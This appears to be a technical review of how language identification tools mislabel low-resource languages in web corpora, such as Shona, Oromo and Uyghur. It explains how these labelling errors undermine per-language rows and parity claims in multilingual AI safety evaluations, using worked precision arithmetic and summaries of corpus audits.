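# Mislabelled Languages and the Reliability of Multilingual Safety Evaluations

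## Language labels and where safety evaluations use them

A multilingual safety evaluation measures how often an AI model gives harmful answers in different languages, and usually reports the results in a table with one row per language. Suppose one row reads "Shona, 12%". Shona is the language of about 11 million people in Zimbabwe and Mozambique, and 12% is the unsafe-response rate, the share of the model's responses to a set of prompts that a human or automatic judge found harmful. The word "Shona" in the table is a language label, a name or code that a person, website or program has attached to text. To interpret the row, a reader needs to know what text was given that label. A Shona speaker may have written the prompts, or a translation program may have produced them without anyone who reads Shona looking at the output. The model may have answered in Shona or in something else.

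*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety test in ten African languages, with 984 prompts in Shona. A language model, Grok 3, wrote the prompts in English around local scenarios. Google's translation service translated them into Shona, and native speakers living in Zimbabwe reviewed and corrected the translations. The language label on the responses had less human review. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the responses under instructions to mark down answers in the wrong language, and human reviewers checked its grades in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba but not in Shona. The paper also reports that there are 266 megabytes of Shona text on the web, a figure taken from MADLAD-400, a large collection of web text that a program sorted by language.

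Claims that a model is equally safe in many languages depend on comparing rows like this one. The comparison is least reliable for low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training and testing, because few people are available to check those rows. Each study defines "low-resource" differently.

### Codes, and where one language stops

ISO 639-3, an international standard, gives each language a three-letter code, such as sna for Shona, zul for Zulu and eng for English. Software and web pages more often use BCP 47, an internet standard that takes the shortest available language code and lets the writer add a script and a region. The tag sn-ZW means Shona as written in Zimbabwe, while sr-Cyrl and sr-Latn distinguish Serbian in Cyrillic from Serbian in Latin letters. A language name alone doesn't specify the script or region, so a row headed "Hindi" could stand for prompts in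 Devanagari, the usual script, or in the Latin-letter spelling that many people type on their phones. A model may handle the two quite differently.

Some ISO 639-3 codes cover a group of languages, called a macrolanguage. The code for Arabic (ara) covers about thirty, including Standard, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, each of which also has its own code. Dataset builders decide whether to split such a group. According to *GlotLID* (Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, 2023), FLORES-200, a set of translated sentences for testing translation programs, separates nine varieties of Arabic. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) reports safety results for 60 languages, with a single row for Arabic but separate rows for Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, whose speakers understand one another with little trouble. A reader can learn little from the Arabic row about safety on prompts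 in Moroccan Arabic.

What counts as Shona is also disputed. Many linguists have classed Ndau, which people speak on both sides of the Zimbabwe–Mozambique border, as a dialect of Shona. But ISO 639-3 gives Ndau a separate code (ndc), and Zimbabwe's 2013 constitution lists both as official languages. Whether a Ndau prompt labelled "Shona" is mislabelled therefore depends on which authority the evaluator follows. Measurement can't settle this, so the evaluator has to state which variety the label means, then have a proficient reader of that variety confirm that the prompt is written in it.

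The same language code can mean different things in different systems. Kargaran and colleagues found that FT176, an older language identification program, uses als for Alemannic German, but in ISO 639-3 that code means Tosk Albanian. Another program, Google's CLD3, uses ku only for Northern Kurdish, although the code covers all of Kurdish. Someone who merges two datasets by code can therefore create a labelling error that neither dataset contained.

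### How a program assigns a label

Language identification, or LID, is the automatic assignment of a language label to a text. GlotLID, the tool that Kargaran and colleagues built with the open-source library fastText, shows how a common design works:

1. The program cuts each word into overlapping strings of two to five characters, called character n-grams, and marks the word's edges. With an underscore for the edge, the Shona greeting "mhoro" gives the two-character strings \_m, mh, ho, or, ro and o\_, and then the longer ones.
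2. For each n-gram it looks up a vector, here a list of 256 numbers. Training on sentences with known labels has fixed these numbers.
3. It adds the vectors up and divides by how many there are. A text of any length becomes a single vector.
4. From that vector it computes a score *z* for every language on its list. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1: the probability of language *l* is exp(*z*ₗ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*) over all the languages on the list.
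5. It outputs the language with the highest probability.

The list of languages is fixed (GlotLID's has 1,832) and the probabilities must add up to 1, so the program cannot answer "none of these". For example, a simplified program that covers only Shona, Zulu and Swahili has to give a sentence in Ndau one of those three labels. If its scores for the three languages are 2, 1 and 0, softmax turns them into 67%, 24% and 9%, and the program labels the sentence Shona. Researchers call Ndau an out-of-model cousin here, meaning a language that the program does not cover and therefore labels as a similar language that it does cover.

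A user can partly address this by setting a threshold, below which the program returns "undetermined". It would do so for the Ndau sentence at a threshold of 70%, but at 50% it would still label the sentence Shona. But Kargaran and colleagues tested their fastText models at 50% and 30% because a threshold of 70% discarded too many correct labels along with the wrong ones.

The design also assumes one language per text. *Automatic Language Identification in Texts* (Jauhiainen, Lui and colleagues, 2018), a survey of more than fifty years of work, treats labels as mutually exclusive, so a document in two languages has to be split into single-language pieces before it can be labelled. Splitting works for a bilingual leaflet but much less well for code-switching, where a speaker uses two or more languages within one sentence or conversation. The survey also makes no distinction between languages,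 varieties and dialects, because an LID system learns whatever classes its builders give it. If they label Ndau sentences as Shona, the system will learn to do the same and will score well for it.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a program labels 10,000 web texts by language, and proficient readers then find that 100 of them are in Shona. The counts in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

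| | Labelled Shona | Labelled something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Shona | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| In another language | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of Shona texts that the program found, which is 90% (90 of 100). The false positive rate is the share of texts in other languages that it wrongly labelled Shona, which is 1% (99 of 9,900). Precision, the share of texts labelled Shona that are in Shona, is only 48% (90 of 189), even though the other two figures look good. For a collection of texts under one label, precision is the same as the in-language rate. F1, the usual score for LID tools, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum), which is 62% here.

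More than half of this "Shona" collection is in other languages, although the program mislabelled only 1% of the texts that were not Shona, because Shona is rare in the sample. Given 5,000 Shona texts and 5,000 others, the same program would label 4,500 of the first group and 50 of the second as Shona, for a precision of 99%. A tool's precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to its precision on the web, where a low-resource language may be one text in many thousands. The false positive rate changes less between the two settings, provided the mix of other languages is similar, and Kargaran and colleagues consider it alongside F1 for their own tool.

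### From a prompt to a published rate

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) describes each step of one evaluation. The researchers used Google Translate to translate 385 harmful English requests into 17 other languages, then collected responses from three models. They labelled the language of every response with langdetect, an LID tool, and excluded responses labelled as neither the target language nor English, along with any that were garbled, shorter than 20 characters or labelled with less than 30% confidence. They translated the remaining non-English responses back into English and passed them to WildGuard, a program that classifies responses as refusals or not. The published rate for a language is the share of harmful prompts that did not get a refusal.

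Multilingual safety evaluations use language labels for the corpora they rely on, the prompts, the responses and, when a study uses real conversations instead of written prompts, the conversation logs.

Long before a safety test is run, models and translation programs learn from web text that LID tools have sorted. FT176 and CLD3, the two tools with the clashing codes, sorted the widely used corpora OSCAR and mC4. Readers of one web corpus found its Shona portion mislabelled, and a translation program that learns from such text may reproduce the error in every prompt it writes. The same kind of sorting decides which languages count as low-resource. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) divided 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages: above 1% for high-resource, below 0.1% for low-resource,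 and medium between them. Three models' refusal rate for harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in the high group to 43.9% in the low one. Mislabelling would have to be severe to lift a language like Yoruba out of the bottom group, so this result probably does not depend on the labels. Finer rankings are less reliable. Ifebi and colleagues put Swahili in the third of four tiers, together with Hindi and Turkish, while Aziz and colleagues put it in the lowest of three.

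For the prompts, the label is usually the target language of a translation request. An evaluator who asks for Shona labels whatever comes back as "Shona". Checks on the translations vary widely. Azime and colleagues had native speakers review them. Neuwinger and colleagues had a language model check that each translated template was in the right language. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic translation-quality score, calibrated by having one native speaker read 20 samples in each of four languages, and applied the same cut-off to the rest. Translations into Tumbuka, a language of Malawi, averaged below 1 on a scale of 100, so the researchers dropped the language. Otherwise, the table would have included 261 test items labelled "Tumbuka". A quality score cannot show whether those items were in bad Tumbuka or not in Tumbuka at all.

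Evaluations nearly always label responses automatically, using either an LID tool, as in *Minionese*, or a language model acting as judge, as in *AfriGuard*. An LID tool can confirm that a response is in the target language only if that language is on its list. The label matters because models often reply to prompts in low-resource languages with text that is neither a refusal nor an answer. *TukaBench* (2026), a test in African languages, classes such replies separately as "deflected", and found that switching from English to African languages mainly raised deflections, with no consistent rise in harmful answers. Azime and colleagues saw the same behaviour and warn that it can make a model look safer than it is. The direction of the error depends on the counting rule. If only harmful answers count as failures, a reply in the wrong language passes as safe. Under the *Minionese* rule, where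 anything but a refusal counts as a successful attack, the same reply would count as unsafe if the language filter missed it.

Logs of real conversations, unlike translated prompts, have no requested language to use as a label, and users rarely state which language they are writing in. The label has to come from an LID tool or from the language setting of the user's app. Chat messages are short, informal and often code-switched, and LID tools do worst on this kind of text.

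### What a parity claim asserts

The safety gap between two languages is the difference between their unsafe-response rates. Safety parity is the claim that this gap is smaller than a stated margin, for example 5 percentage points. A finding of "no significant difference" is much weaker, because it can occur even when the gap is large, but people often treat it as evidence of parity.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on the same 75 prompts in English and five other languages. The model gave no unsafe responses in English and five in Tagalog, a rate of 6.7%. If it were equally safe in both languages, each of those five prompts would have been as likely to fail in English as in Tagalog. The chance of all five failing in the same language would then be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, which is not significant by the usual 5% convention.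 An evaluator could truthfully report that the test found no significant difference between English and Tagalog, even though the 95% confidence interval for the Tagalog rate runs from about 3% to 15% and the data are compatible with a gap of ten points. Across all five non-English languages, the model gave 35 unsafe responses to 375 prompts, which is hard to attribute to chance.

Using fewer prompts makes it easier to find no significant difference but harder to show parity, because parity requires the whole plausible range of the gap to lie inside the margin. Statisticians call testing for parity in this way equivalence testing.

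Readers can infer parity from a table even when its publisher doesn't claim it. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists the scores of 14 models on 670 English prompts next to their scores on 2,680 prompts in four languages. Grok 4.3 scores 0.72 in both columns and Llama 3.3 70B scores 0.64 in both. But the four-language column includes the English prompts, which makes every gap between English and the other three languages look a quarter smaller. Gemini 2.5 Flash drops from 0.65 to 0.53 in the table, but its score on the other three languages alone is roughly 0.49. An average over three languages can also stay the same while the model does better in one and worse in another. To claim parity for any one of those languages, the publisher would have to report that language's own score, an interval around its gap from English, and the largest gap that would still count as parity.

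## What human readers found in web corpora

Builders of web corpora download billions of pages and sort them by language with an LID tool. They have usually judged the result by training a model on it and testing that model in a few languages that have plenty of text. Few people have read the text labelled as smaller languages.

The first clear warning came from *Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020). The team, at Google Research, wanted a corpus in a thousand languages, so it trained LID models on up to 1,629 language varieties. Like GlotLID, the models used character n-grams. They did well on labelled text held out from training, where the largest had a median F1 of 97.9%. To study the errors closely, the team ran a smaller model, which covered 224 languages with a median F1 of 96.8%, on about 100 billion web documents. The team kept a sentence only if its label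 matched the most common label in its document.

Speakers of 17 languages, or of closely related ones, then read samples of at least 100 sentences labelled as each language. The median share of sentences actually in the labelled language was 5.5%. Divehi, the language of the Maldives, has its own script and had a rate of 98.8%. The rate was 49% for Twi, 37% for Kinyarwanda, 5% for Oromo, 2% for Swiss German and 0% for Guinea-Bissau Creole. In 16 of the 17 languages, most of the sampled text was not in the labelled language, though 17 languages can't represent all 224.

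### Why a rare language needs a tiny error rate

Much of the gap between the test scores and the corpora comes from how rare these languages are on the web. Suppose a crawl contains *N* texts, and a share *x* of them is in the target language. A tool with recall *r* finds *xrN* of those. The other (1 − *x*)*N* texts are in other languages, and a tool with false positive rate *f* adds (1 − *x*)*fN* of them to the collection. *N* cancels out of the precision formula:

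precision = *xr* / (*xr* + (1 − *x*)*f*)

The invented counts in the previous section had *x* = 1%, *r* = 90% and *f* = 1%, which again gives 48%. Caswell and colleagues work through a case closer to the real web. They assume 100 billion pages, of which 10,000 are in the target language, and a tool with 99% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01%, about the average they measured for one of their own n-gram models. The tool finds 9,900 of the 10,000 target-language pages, but it also mislabels 0.01% of the remaining pages, or 10 million. Just under 0.1% of the resulting corpus is in the target language.

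By the same formula, for half of the corpus to be in-language, the false positives could not outnumber the 9,900 correct pages, so the tool could wrongly assign only about one page in ten million to the language. For 90% to be in-language, the limit is about one in ninety million. Ordinary test sets are too small to measure rates this low. On a test set with 1,000 sentences in each of 200 languages, a tool with a false positive rate of one in a million would probably make no false positive errors for that language.

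The false positive rate also depends on which other languages are in the crawl. A tool that often mislabels English as Nigerian Pidgin, but rarely mislabels Finnish or Thai that way, can have a low average rate and still produce a "Pidgin" corpus that is nearly all English. Caswell and colleagues therefore advise developers to report false positive rates against the web's major languages and to have people read samples of the crawled text.

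### What ended up under the wrong label

The kind of error tended to differ by language. Half of the sentences in the "Oromo" crawl contained the English word "essay" at least three times. Oromo, a major language of Ethiopia, is very different from English, but "essa" is its fifth most common four-letter string. The program adds up evidence from every n-gram, so a repeated word can outweigh the rest of a sentence.

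Nigerian Pidgin can be hard to distinguish from English because the two languages are similar. They are easy to tell apart in casual writing, where Pidgin speakers use words like "wetin" for "what", but formal writing can be identical in both. For example, a line giving someone's date of birth may be correct Pidgin and correct English. The web has so much more English than Pidgin that even occasional mislabelling fills the Pidgin corpus with English.

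Most of the text labelled Uyghur was Kazakh and Kyrgyz written in Arabic script, which people use in China. The program had been trained on those two languages only in Cyrillic, so it gave the Arabic-script text the closest label it had, which was Uyghur.

Much of the text was not language, or was language in an odd form. Badly decoded PDF files made up 91% of the crawl for Varhadi, a language of central India, and 93% of the sentences labelled Dimli, a language of eastern Turkey, contained web page code. Most of the text labelled Chechen was Russian with a space after every letter. Some internet users write English with Cherokee characters because they look like decorative Latin letters, and the program labelled the result Cherokee. Anyone can spot a broken PDF in a few seconds, but it takes someone who reads Uyghur or Kazakh to notice that a fluent paragraph in one has been labelled as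 the other.

The team tried three filters on the crawl. The first kept a sentence if at least 20% of its words were on a list of known words in the language. The second required at least one word from a short list of words common in the language but rare elsewhere on the web. The third was a neural network trained partly on the noisy crawl. The table gives the in-language rate before and after each filter, in percent.

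| Language | No filter | 20% known words | One distinctive word | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aymara | 2 | 86 | 76 | 95 |
| Oromo | 5 | 78 | 80 | 33 |
| Bhojpuri | 4 | 3 | 4 | 83 |
| Cherokee | 16 | 95 | 97 | 47 |
| Swiss German | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Guinea-Bissau Creole | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 5.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 71.2 |

Word lists filter English out of the Oromo corpus well because the two languages share few words. They barely help with Bhojpuri, which shares much of its vocabulary with Hindi. The neural network separates Bhojpuri from Hindi well but misses English written in Cherokee letters. No filter was best for every language, so a builder who uses only one will leave some corpora mostly in the wrong language, and can identify them only by having someone read the text.

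Caswell and colleagues also read the 30 smallest corpora in OSCAR, which other researchers had sorted with the FT176 tool. The median in-language rate was 89%, far higher than in their own crawl, although Somali and Neapolitan scored zero. The median corpus had only about 40 sentences. FT176 is more conservative in labelling rare languages, so the text it keeps is cleaner, but it misses most of the text that exists in those languages.

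### The audit of 205 corpora

Google's crawl was private, so the next step was to check the public corpora researchers were already using. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, recruited 51 volunteers from the language technology community who between them were proficient in about 70 languages. The volunteers read samples from 205 corpora in five datasets, with each corpus covering one language or language pair. OSCAR and mC4 contain text in single languages. The other three datasets contain pairs of sentences that are supposed to be translations of each other, for training translation programs. CCAligned takes these pairs from web pages that exist in two languages, ParaCrawl from selected websites, and WikiMatrix from Wikipedia.

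For each corpus, the volunteers checked about 100 random lines, or all of them if there were fewer. One person marked each line as correct, in the wrong language, or not language at all. Sentence pairs could also be marked as mistranslated, meaning that both sides were in the right languages but differed in meaning. Checking 100 lines of clean English took under two minutes, but a language the reader didn't know could take two hours of looking up words and searching for the source page.

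The readers found no correct lines in 15 of the 205 corpora, and fewer than half the lines were correct in 87. The next table shows the averages for each dataset as percentages. Languages are weighted equally in every column except the last.

| Dataset | Correct | Mistranslated | Wrong language | Not language | Wrong language, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 29.3 | 29.5 | 9.4 | 31.4 | 3.6 |
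| ParaCrawl | 76.1 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| WikiMatrix | 23.7 | 68.2 | 6.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| OSCAR | 87.2 | – | 6.3 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| mC4 | 72.4 | – | 16.0 | 11.4 | 2.3 |

The figure of 87, often cited as evidence of mislabelling, covers several problems. WikiMatrix accounts for 19 of the 87, mainly because its sentence pairs describe different facts. None of the pairs in its Tajik corpus were correct, but only 4% were in the wrong language. More than half the lines were in another language in only 8 of the 205 corpora, and more than half were not language at all in another 21. The 15 corpora without a correct line varied widely in size. Nine had fewer than 100 lines, and two of those had only one. CCAligned's Tswana, Fula and Wolof corpora each had more than 70,000 sentence pairs, but the samples contained nothing usable.

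A corpus can do harm even when well under half of it is wrong. In mC4, which does not pair sentences with translations, 35% of the sampled Sesotho lines were in another language, as were 30% of the Zulu and 40% of the Javanese. Half of the Marathi sample was in another language, although Marathi has more than 80 million speakers and nearly 8 million sentences in mC4. Across the five datasets, African languages had some of the worst data, as did small languages related to a larger one nearby, such as North Frisian and Neapolitan.

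The least accurate corpora were those meant to be in an unusual script for their language. CCAligned's Urdu was entirely correct in the usual script and 0.5% correct in Latin letters. Of the four mC4 corpora that were mostly in the wrong language, three were supposed to be Bulgarian, Japanese and Chinese in Latin letters. The "Japanese" corpus included Spanish, French, English and Portuguese. Evaluators therefore can't rely on these corpora for test examples of Hindi, Urdu or Arabic in Latin letters.

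### How an average hides the small languages

The last two columns for wrong-language text in the table differ because they are averaged differently. In mC4, 16.0% of the text is in the wrong language if every language counts equally (the macro-average), but only 2.3% if each language is weighted by its number of sentences (the micro-average). English and Shona illustrate the difference. mC4 has 3.08 billion English sentences and 326,000 Shona sentences, and 1% of the English sample and 58% of the Shona sample were in another language. The macro-average of the two is about 30%. The micro-average is 1.02%, because English has more than 9,000 times as many sentences, and it would be 1.01% if the Shona corpus had no wrong-language text.

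Both averages are correct, but they measure different things. The micro-average measures how much of the total training text is mislabelled, which is very little. Someone who wants to know whether a model has learned from real Shona needs the figure for Shona. In a random sample of sentences from mC4, 63% would come from its eight largest languages, all of which are nearly clean, so a spot check of the whole dataset would find little wrong. OSCAR's builders tested it by training models in Bulgarian, Catalan, Danish, Finnish and Indonesian, so their tests would also have missed mislabelling in languages with less text.

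Larger corpora tended to be of higher quality in all five datasets. The rank correlation between size and quality was 0.66 for mC4 and 0.37 for OSCAR, where 1 means the two rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated. A macro-average over the audited languages is only a rough guide to a dataset's overall quality, because the volunteers deliberately picked many of the smallest corpora.

### Shona, Hawaiian and sign languages

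Only 37% of the lines labelled Shona in mC4 and 45% of those labelled Hawaiian were correct. Much of the text mislabelled as Shona was Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. Both are Bantu languages and share many word beginnings and endings, but a speaker of one can't read the other. CLD3, the tool that sorted mC4, did not have Kinyarwanda on its list, so it labelled the text as a similar-looking language. Much of the "Hawaiian" was Twi, from Ghana. The two languages are unrelated, so checking a list of Hawaiian's known relatives would not have revealed the mistake.

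Some safety benchmarks take their prompts from mC4. More of the text labelled "Shona" in that corpus is in other languages than in Shona.

Labels can also be wrong when no LID tool is involved. JW300, a set of translations from the Jehovah's Witnesses website, uses the site's language codes. Kreutzer and colleagues found that 48 of its 417 codes were for sign languages, although the text was in spoken languages, mostly English or Spanish. The "Zambian Sign Language" corpus paired English sentences with copies of themselves. These codes probably came from pages that carried videos with sign-language interpretation. A count of JW300's languages by code would include all 48 sign languages.

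The audit calls the effect of such lists "representation washing". A long list of languages gives an impression of progress, so people may put less effort into collecting real text. A safety table with dozens of rows carries the same risk, because readers will take each row as evidence that someone has tested that language.

### What filtering costs

Kreutzer and colleagues tried filtering CCAligned with a second LID tool, deleting any text where the tool's label differed from the corpus's, and checked the results against the volunteers' labels. CLD3 did poorly, with an average precision of 41%. A neural LID model of the kind that had worked in the 2020 study did better. In corpora that were less than half correct, it raised median precision from 14% to 44%, but recall fell by 77.5%, so the filter also removed most of the correct text.

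Lingala improved from 8% to 80% and Oromo from 2% to 33%. Each had started with about 22,000 sentence pairs, and the filter left roughly 3,000 for Lingala and 1,000 for Oromo, probably too few to train a translation program. Builders can discard anything doubtful when a language has hundreds of millions of sentences, but for Oromo they must choose between a corpus that is mostly wrong and one that is too small to use, unless people collect more text.

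A safety evaluator is in a better position than a developer because a test needs only a few hundred prompts per language. Proficient readers can check all of them, so the evaluator does not have to accept whatever text passes a filter.

### From bad corpora to bad translations

Kreutzer and colleagues ran a small test of whether errors in a corpus carry over into translations. They used one translation program, M2M-124, which was trained on WikiMatrix, CCAligned and similar data. For the 21 languages in both the audit and a trusted set of human translations, they compared the share of correct lines in the corpus with the quality of the program's output.

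For translation into English, the rank correlation between a corpus's share of correct sentences and translation quality was 0.44. With 21 languages, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Corpus size correlated more strongly with translation quality, at 0.66. The best predictor, at 0.73, was the share of correct sentences multiplied by corpus size, which estimates how many correct sentences the corpus contains.

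Safety evaluators translate in the other direction, from English. In that direction, the correlation between translation scores and the share of correct lines was only 0.32, which could easily be chance. The correlation with the number of correct sentences was 0.80, but the correlation with corpus size alone was already 0.74. These scores are also harder to compare between languages, because the scoring method depends on the output language.

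This is the audit's only evidence on the link, and it is weak evidence about language labels in particular. The comparison counts mistranslated pairs and broken text as incorrect, along with text in the wrong language, and the first two were far more common in these datasets. A translation program probably produces worse Oromo if its Oromo training data is mostly English, but an evaluator can find out how often it produces something other than Oromo only by having someone read the translated prompts.

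### How far to trust the audit

A sample of 100 lines gives only a rough estimate of the wrong-language share. For Shona in mC4, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 68%. That is precise enough to show a serious problem, but not to rank Shona against Corsican, whose estimate is 48%.

Some readers did not know the language they were checking, so Kreutzer and colleagues had non-speakers repeat some of the speakers' work to see how much this mattered. When choosing only between correct and incorrect, the non-speakers agreed with the speakers on 79% of CCAligned lines on average. Agreement on all six categories was 66% for CCAligned and 98% for OSCAR, where most samples were either plainly fine or plainly broken. Non-speakers can therefore reject a bad corpus quickly but are poor judges of a plausible one. The true rates of correct text are probably somewhat lower than the published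 ones, because the instructions told readers to be lenient and to accept a line if most of it was in the right language.

Even speakers had trouble with text in related dialects, because the scheme had no category for it. A reader who found Ndau in the Shona corpus would have had to decide alone whether to accept it.

The audited text is now old. The OSCAR sample came from a crawl in November 2018, and CCAligned from pages collected between 2013 and 2020. Developers have since built larger corpora with newer tools, and several knew about this audit and tried to avoid the faults it found.

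### Whether newer corpora are better

Mislabelling has become less common for languages with a fair amount of web text. It has probably declined for low-resource languages too, because corpus builders now look for it, but too few people have read the resulting corpora to say by how much. Confusion between closely related languages remains common.

The strongest evidence of improvement comes from *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), which describes a corpus of 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in almost 200 languages. Native or fluent speakers of 23 languages read between 50 and 1,000 documents in each. For 18 languages, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of documents in the wrong language was at most 4%. The table directly compares this share, as 95% intervals, for three languages that had noticeable errors in mC4. The mC4 intervals are calculated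 from the published sample figures.

| Language | mC4, share of sentences | HPLT 3.0, share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 15–26% | 0–4% |
| Galician | 8–21% | 0–3% |
| Yoruba | 9–23% | 4–11% |

Hindi and Galician clearly improved, but the two intervals for Yoruba overlap. Part of the difference may come from the unit of measurement. An English sentence in a Hindi document counted as an error in the mC4 audit, but the HPLT readers judged whole documents and would have accepted that document.

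Most of the 23 languages were large European or Asian ones, because the team could check only languages for which it had readers. The closest to low-resource languages were Yoruba and Asturian, a regional language of Spain, and both had more errors than most. Between 19% and 31% of the Asturian documents were in another language, often Spanish. Bosnian had the worst result, at 66% to 75%.

In *OpenLID-v3*, Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) traced the Bosnian error to the list of languages in HPLT's LID tool. The list included Serbian only in Cyrillic, so the tool labelled Serbian written in Latin letters as Bosnian or Croatian. The same mistake filled the Uyghur corpus with Kazakh in 2020. Because Serbian and Bosnian are so similar, the practical damage is smaller than for Shona. But a model trained on this corpus would have learned its "Bosnian" mainly from Serbian text, which matters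 for evaluations that report the two languages separately, as Neuwinger and colleagues do.

Web corpora have continued to mislabel other languages as Uyghur. For *MC²*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2023) inspected all 654 websites that supplied the Uyghur text in CulturaX, a cleaned combination of mC4 and newer releases of OSCAR. Of that text, 16% was Kazakh or Arabic, and the sizes they give for the corrected parts imply that nearly all of this was Kazakh. The figure for OSCAR was 33%. (The paper's introduction gives 34% for CulturaX, but this doesn't fit the paper's own data and looks like the OSCAR figure.) Both corpora are far better than the mostly non-Uyghur crawl of 2020, but 16% is still a large error for a corpus that had already been cleaned. The check was quick because minority-language text comes from relatively few websites, and a person can label a whole site at once.

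Other corpus builders have checked many more languages in less depth. *MADLAD-400* (Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues, 2023) describes a review of all 498 languages in the first version of the corpus of that name, which researchers at Google built. Two of the researchers divided up the languages and looked at 20 documents in each, although they did not speak most of the languages. The team dropped 79 languages and renamed or merged five corpora that turned out to be in the wrong language. Native speakers of the languages concerned, or of related ones, looked at six more corpora that seemed suspicious.

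This review did what it was meant to do and removed the worst cases, but it can't show that the remaining corpora are clean. The rule was to keep a language unless most of its text was noise. Even if all 20 documents checked look right, as many as one in seven of the rest could be wrong, at 95% confidence. A reviewer who doesn't know the language can also easily mistake a closely related one for it.

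FineWeb2 covers the most languages, with text in 1,868 combinations of language and script. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) sorted the text with GlotLID and found that text in a larger related language sometimes made up more than 90% of a low-resource corpus. To identify the affected corpora, they listed words that are common in each language and rare in others, then counted the documents that contained none of them. Most corpora had very little foreign text by this measure, but in about a third of some 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the documents had none of the listed words. They filtered those corpora by removing such documents, unless the web address pointed to the language.

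Filtering by word list is an imperfect substitute for reading the documents. A document in a related language may contain a listed word by accident, and a genuine document in an English-based pidgin may contain none. People read samples in three lower-resource languages and found that the filter improved precision by almost 30% in some of them. This supports the method, but nearly all of the other languages remain unchecked by readers.

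Correctly labelled text can also be a poor sample of a language. In 70% of FineWeb2's corpora, more than half of the documents come from websites about the Bible or from Wikipedia. Kudugunta and colleagues noted large amounts of Bible text in 141 of their 498 languages. This is partly because little else exists online in these languages, and partly because LID tools are trained on Bible translations for many languages and recognise that kind of text best. A model trained mostly on scripture in a language has had few examples of how its speakers would type a request, harmful or not.

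Newer LID tools address some of the known causes of mislabelling. Fedorova and colleagues added Latin-script Serbian to theirs, along with a label for text that is not language. Before that, broken or unfamiliar text had collected under certain labels, which the team calls "trash bins". One was Ligurian, a language of north-western Italy, which also received text in Francoprovençal, a neighbouring language the tool had no label for. The new tool recognised 55 of the 110 Latin-script Serbian documents in a sample from HPLT 3.0, while GlotLID recognised 4. The old version had labelled most of the 110 as Bosnian. FineWeb2 relies on GlotLID, so its Bosnian and Croatian corpora may also contain mislabelled Serbian.

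For the next release, HPLT 4.0, the developers accept a label only when their tool and GlotLID agree. This gave the lowest false positive rates on all three general tests, but it discards good text, as filtering did in CCAligned. In a test on languages of Italy, requiring agreement removed 45% of the Venetian samples. The team acknowledges that none of these tests is a large sample of ordinary web pages. CommonLID, a newer test set of web text with human labels, fills part of that gap. The agreement rule did worst on informal writing. When the team tried it on the posts of about 120 Twitter users who wrote in Bosnian, Croatian or Serbian, the two tools agreed on none of them.

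## Tests of language identification on short, informal and mixed text

A prompt or a refusal may be only five words long, while a web page usually has many sentences from which a LID tool can identify the language. People typing to a chatbot also misspell words, drop accents, mix languages and write in whatever script their keyboard offers. Developers mostly test LID tools on clean, translated sentences, so published scores are a poor guide to how well the tools handle such text.

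### Text length

Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, compared GlotLID's output on whole sentences and on single words. On average, the tool gave the correct language a probability of 0.98 for a sentence and 0.31 for a word. For most words the probability was close to zero. These figures are not accuracy rates, and no tool could reach 0.98 on words because many words belong to several languages. But GlotLID made mistakes that an English speaker would not. It labelled "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian. It also ranked Norwegian first for the single words "same" and "lady".

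GlotLID averages evidence over the whole text, so one misleading word has little effect on the label of a twenty-word sentence but can determine the label of a two-word message.

Training on isolated words can partly fix this problem. GlotLID was trained on full sentences, so Radoła and colleagues trained a similar tool on both sentences and isolated words in 125 Latin-script languages. On text of 6 to 10 characters, its F1 was 0.14 higher than GlotLID's, and it did no worse on longer text. A version trained only on sentences in the same 125 languages scored almost the same as GlotLID, so the gain did not come from having fewer languages to choose from. For single words, the improved tool still gave the correct language an average probability of only 0.50.

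Researchers have long known that short texts are hard to identify. In *Improved Text Language Identification for the South African Languages*, Duvenhage, Ntini and Ramonyai (2017) wanted a tool for chatbots, which may have only 15 or 20 characters to work with. They used a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each five-character string as a separate piece of evidence and multiplies the odds. To illustrate with whole words, suppose each word of a Zulu text is 1.5 times as likely to occur in Zulu as in Xhosa, a closely related language. Two words then give odds of 2.25 to 1 for Zulu, a probability of 69%. Ten words give odds of about 58 to 1, or 98%.

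On South Africa's eleven official languages, the classifier's error rate was 0.1% at 100 characters and 7.0% at 15. Earlier work by Botha and Barnard had reported 17% at 15 characters. The classifier was least accurate on Zulu, recognising only 81% of the 15-character texts and labelling most of the others as Ndebele, Xhosa or Swati, which belong to the same family. It identified the right family for 99.2% of all texts. Adding a word list for each language cut the overall error to 4.8% and raised accuracy on Zulu to 89%. The test conditions were favourable because the classifier had to distinguish only eleven languages and the training and test texts came from the same collection.

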